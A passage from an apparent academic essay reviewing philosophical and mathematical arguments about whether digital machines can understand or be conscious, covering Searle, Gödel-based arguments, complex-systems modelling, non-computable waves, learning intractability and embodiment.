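Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot, so that a camera and arms would connect its symbols to things. Searle answered that the camera would only deliver more symbols. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend him by following the signal through the robot. A sensor turns light into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into numbers, and the program handles only the numbers. However, most of the brain doesn't receive light either, only nerve impulses from the eyes. Searle therefore needs a reason why impulses can carry meaning and numbers can't. He says that brains have the right "causal powers",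 but he doesn't say which powers these are.

Bishop and Nasuto also repeat Searle's remark that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated pocket calculator does add. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that imitating an information process can amount to carrying it out, and that cognition is such a process. We can't tell from the storm example whether understanding is more like rain or addition.

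Even if Searle is right, he hasn't shown that no digital machine can understand. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he wrote that "only a machine could think", and he counted brains as machines. He denied that a program by itself is sufficient for understanding. A computer is also a physical object, so the stronger conclusion requires the further premise that digital hardware lacks whatever causal powers let brains understand.

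### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) argued that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can. They started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system F consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Con(F) is the statement that F is consistent, which means that nobody can derive a contradiction such as 0 = 1 from it. Gödel proved that, for any F that includes enough arithmetic,

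if F is consistent, then F does not prove Con(F)

Suppose a mathematician is a digital machine. Then some formal system F produces everything she can prove. But, as Campero and colleagues summarize the argument, people can often see that a formal system is consistent. If she can see that F is consistent, she knows something that F can't prove, so F does not produce everything she can prove.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the standard reply in 1960. Gödel's theorem shows what follows if F is consistent, and a machine can prove the theorem too. To do better than the machine, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and the F that describes her own mind would be so large that she could hardly check it. People have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, trusted his axioms until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction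 in them in 1902.

A machine can also add Con(F) to its axioms. The new system can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can add that statement as well, and so on. Lucas and Penrose would have to show that people can continue this process further than any machine. The theorem also applies only to consistent systems. People contradict themselves, and a program that reasons like a person might too. Alan Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine can't be intelligent if we expect it to be infallible.

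This argument concerns a competence, but a very unusual one. Almost all ordinary mathematics can be done in standard formal systems, so Lucas and Penrose gave no reason to expect that a computer would fail at olympiad problems or most mathematical research. For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath doesn't refute them.

### Modelling a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that machines can never have general intelligence. They don't think machines can even match crows. They say the only way to build general intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. They claim that nobody can make such a model of any complex system, including the brain, and they compare trying to build a generally intelligent machine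 to trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

Part of the difficulty is chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error d₀ in the starting state grows roughly as

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

where λ sets the speed of the growth. If the error doubles at every step, a mistake of one part in a quadrillion becomes as large as the system itself after about 50 steps. A digital computer has to round most numbers, so it can't avoid such errors.

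Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems, and then conclude that none ever could. They offer no proof of impossibility like Turing's. He proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead review existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary advance would never come. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, someone could have made a similar case against a mathematics of motion.

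Rapaport also denies that engineers have to copy the brain. A program may produce intelligent behaviour by a different method, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list in different ways. It also doesn't have to predict what a particular brain will do next. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day three months from now, but it can generate weather that would be normal for Paris. Similarly, a program could give intelligent answers without exactly matching those of a particular person.

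Rapaport reads Landgrebe and Smith as demanding a perfect model, and answers that people aren't perfect either. A self-driving car, for example, only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. But that reading may be unfair. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains that they call a model adequate if its predictions are accurate enough to rely on in the situation where someone needs them. The disagreement is then about whether a machine can be reliable enough, and pointing out that people make mistakes doesn't settle it.

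One of Landgrebe and Smith's arguments, which Simon calls the Coping Argument, is that the world is full of complex systems that no one can model adequately, yet people cope well with it. Landgrebe and Smith infer that people don't cope by computing. But a system can cope with something it can't predict. Turbulence is one of their examples of a process that mathematics can't predict, and the air in a heated room is turbulent. A digital thermostat still keeps the room at 20 degrees by repeatedly measuring the temperature and correcting it. The robot arm controlled by V-JEPA 2 works similarly, taking a new picture after each movement.

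Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language have not held up well. Rapaport quotes them as saying that it is "impossible to even begin to collect" the data a neural network would need to respond appropriately in any conversation. Their book came out in August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Language models still misunderstand people, but they now hold long conversations on almost any subject. The failure matters because the prediction rests on the same premise as the rest of their case, that nobody can adequately model a complex system.

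The argument also isn't specific to digital machines. An engineer who programs an analog computer with equations needs a mathematical model too. But brains evolved without anyone modelling them first, and people can train a neural network without a model of the brain.

### Waves that no program can calculate

Some mathematical results seem to favour analog machines more directly. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the equation for waves in three dimensions can have a solution that no digital computer can calculate, even when a computer can calculate the starting wave to any accuracy.

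A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose the wave starts at rest and its strength depends only on the distance r from a centre, according to a function f(r). At time t, in suitable units, the strength at the centre is

f(t) + t × f′(t)

where f′ is the slope of f. At t = 1, this is f(1) + f′(1). The starting wave can be a sum of ever finer ripples, in which the nth ripple has a height of at most 2⁻ⁿ. To calculate f to a given accuracy, a program only needs the first few ripples, because the rest are too small to matter. But a tiny ripple can be steep, so it can affect the slope a great deal. A mathematician can choose the ripples so that their slopes encode the answers to Turing's problem about which programs stop. No program can then calculate f′(1) to every desired accuracy, and so none can calculate the strength of the wave at the centre.

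A physical wave of this kind would reach a strength that no program can calculate. Campero and colleagues cite such results as evidence that analog devices can do things that digital ones can't. They add that nobody knows whether the brain computes anything that digital computers can't, or whether consciousness would need such computation.

Noise makes it doubtful that a brain could use such a process. The sixtieth ripple is at most about 10⁻¹⁸ times the wave's overall scale, and random disturbances in a brain would be vastly larger. If a neuron's voltage can vary over 100 millivolts with about one millivolt of random noise, other neurons can distinguish roughly 100 levels, which a digital computer can represent with seven bits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a very small amount of noise limits what a broad class of analog networks can reliably compute to what a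 machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute.

The example also needs a starting wave whose slope no program can calculate. If a program can calculate the slope as well as the strength, it can use the formula to calculate the later wave. The brain might still depend on unknown physics. Penrose looked for a non-computable process in the collapse of quantum states, and he and Stuart Hameroff suggested that it happens in microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons. But to show that digital machines lack competence, someone would have to find such a process and show that thinking depends on it.

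Analog processing may matter for consciousness even if it computes nothing new. In *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, Arvan and Maley start from panpsychism, the view that very simple forms of experience are basic features of matter, like mass or charge. They argue that a brain could combine these into one coherent experience through analog representation, as when neurons in the ear fire faster as a sound gets louder. In a digital code, the physical quantities don't have to rise with the number they represent. When a binary counter goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), for example, the number of high voltages falls from three to one. Arvan and Maley conclude that a digital machine's experiences might be scrambled, but only if panpsychism is true, which they don't claim to have shown. Their argument doesn't imply that such a machine would perform worse at any task.

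### Copying what a machine has learned

Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer, has argued that digital computation has an important advantage for learning. Two digital computers can run exactly the same network with the same weights. A company can therefore give a thousand copies different data, let each work out how its weights should change, and average the results:

new w = old w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀) / 1000

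Each g is the slope that one copy calculated for the weight w. After the update, every copy has learned from the data all the others processed.

People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same connections. They have to explain things to each other, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits, while a large network has many billions of weights. An analog chip could have the same problem. If a network learns to exploit the quirks of its chip, its weights may be useless on another. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. It is attractive because it might use much less energy.

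Copying lets one machine benefit from far more experience than a person could have in a lifetime. It doesn't reduce the total experience a system needs, so it doesn't resolve Lake and colleagues' complaint about how much data networks use. Anyone who argues that analog machines would understand better has to weigh the advantage of copying against whatever they think digital machines lack.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

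A more recent argument comes from the mathematics of how long computations take. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can get as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and who can use any learning method. Her method must find a program of limited size that behaves appropriately in new situations somewhat more often than chance.

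Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no practical method can always do this, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. They show that a fast learning method, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, would also provide a fast way to solve a whole class of problems called NP-hard, with the help of some random choices. Most experts assume that no such way exists. They conclude that engineers can't produce human-like intelligence by training machines on data in any realistic amount of time.

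Michael Guerzhoy replied in the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers learning methods that have to handle a very wide range of possible relations between situations and behaviour, including some that are deliberately hard to learn. Human behaviour is one particular relation, and it may be much easier to learn. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem) is NP-hard, yet computers have found the shortest route through many large sets of real places because those sets aren't the worst cases.

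Guerzhoy thinks that anyone trying to repair the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and would have to take into account that every learning system favours some solutions over others, as convolutional networks do when they process pictures.

Children also pose a problem for the pessimist, because they learn human behaviour in a few years, probably by starting with much of what they need. If so, an engineer could also give a machine a suitable starting point, as the programmers of BPL did for handwritten letters.

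Van Rooij and colleagues don't reject the idea that thinking is computation. They think that a program with human-like intelligence may exist but that nobody can find it by learning from data. Their proof would limit an analog learner in the same way, unless analog machines could solve NP-hard problems quickly.

### Does a mind need a living body?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson connect consciousness with life. Living things are autopoietic, meaning they continually make and repair their own parts and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. Events can therefore be good or bad for a living thing, but not for a program. According to Campero and colleagues, Seth also thinks that the need to keep the body in order shapes every level of an organism, so we can't separate mind from brain as we separate software from hardware. Bishop and Nasuto similarly think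 that consciousness depends on metabolism.

The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons respond to blood flow, to gases that pass through their walls and to slow chemical changes inside them. She argues that a part able to do all this would probably have to be another neuron, and Schwitzgebel agrees. This undermines the argument that someone whose neurons were replaced by chips one at a time would stay conscious. But it doesn't show that a machine with a different design couldn't be conscious.

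Schwitzgebel makes two objections to the argument from autopoiesis. First, its supporters show that life and consciousness fit together well, but they don't explain why something that doesn't maintain itself couldn't be conscious. Second, a machine might maintain itself, like his imagined solar-powered robot that looks for light, replaces its faulty parts and seals cracks in its shell. A supporter could reject this example because the robot doesn't constantly rebuild itself from molecules, as a cell does, but would then have to explain why repair must be molecular to matter.

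He also points out that any other intelligent species in the universe probably don't have our exact biology, and it would be odd if only our kind were conscious. So consciousness probably doesn't need human neurons in particular, though it might still need a living body of some kind.

Like Landgrebe and Smith's argument, this one doesn't distinguish digital machines from analog ones. An analog chip with no metabolism would also fail the requirement, and a self-maintaining robot might meet it even with a digital computer inside. Bishop and Nasuto allow that artificial consciousness may be possible in a system with the right physical organisation.

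### From consciousness to understanding

Most of these arguments need an additional premise before they count against understanding in a different sense from the one they started with.

| Argument | What it is directly about | Premise that would extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Meaning; Searle later applied it to consciousness | A system must grasp meaning to perform well on new cases |
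| Gödel's theorem | Competence in mathematics | Only a conscious mind can see that a formal system is consistent |
| Complex systems | Competence in general | A system without general competence can't grasp meaning |
| Non-computable processes | Competence, if the brain uses them | Consciousness or meaning needs the same processes |
| Analog magnitudes and panpsychism | Consciousness | Understanding needs coherent experience |
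| Intractable learning | Competence acquired from data | There is no other way for a machine to grasp meaning |
| Living body | Consciousness | Understanding needs consciousness |

The premise that understanding needs consciousness is the most important, because the arguments from panpsychism and from the living body both depend on it. It is plausible for some words, since someone who has never felt pain may be missing part of what "pain" means. It is much less plausible for "prime number" or "mortgage", which nobody learns by having a particular feeling.

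The premise is weaker still if understanding means competence, because people can act competently even when their conscious judgment is wrong. In some visual illusions, one object looks smaller than another of the same size. Schwitzgebel cites experiments in which people reported the illusion but opened their fingers equally wide when they reached for each object. Their hands responded to the correct size although they consciously misjudged it. AlphaGo also plays Go extremely well, though few people think it is conscious.

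If general competence, unlike skill at Go, requires consciousness, then a digital machine that showed general competence would be evidence that such machines can be conscious. Anyone who accepts this requirement and is sure that digital machines can't be conscious must predict that they will never show general competence. That prediction is risky, and the arguments about consciousness don't by themselves show which tasks the machines should fail.

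Schwitzgebel has a more cautious argument for doubting that language models are conscious. A viceroy butterfly looks like a poisonous monarch, so a predator that knew about the resemblance couldn't infer from the viceroy's wings that it was poisonous. Similarly, developers train language models to produce text like ours, so we can't infer from the models' fluency that they have the experiences that usually underlie such text. He stresses that this doesn't show they lack experiences. The argument also has less force against claims of competence, because winning an unfamiliar game is itself a competent performance, whatever the machine was trained to imitate.

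### What the four critics need

None of the four critiques depends on these arguments, and some conflict with them. Bender and Koller's octopus resembles the man in the Chinese room, but they allow that a system could learn meaning if its data connected words to the world. Searle rejected this in his answer to the robot reply. Marcus wants machines to apply exact rules to symbols, which is what the man in the room does, so if Searle is right, Marcus's hybrids would become more competent without grasping any meaning. LeCun would give his machine built-in penalties for states like hunger and pain, but these would be numbers in a program, and Seth and Thompson would say that nothing was at stake for the machine. Lake and colleagues offered a digital program as an example of learning done well.

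The independent arguments don't depend on the critiques either. Searle, Lucas and Penrose published theirs long before deep learning succeeded, and Landgrebe and Smith say theirs applies to any AI software anyone might invent.

A pessimist can't combine these arguments with the critiques by using them to explain the failures that the critics found. Arguments about meaning and consciousness don't predict that a machine will fail at Frostbite or misread "jump twice". Limits on what programs can compute don't explain these failures either, because an ordinary program can copy odd numbers, translate every SCAN command and learn a letter from one example.
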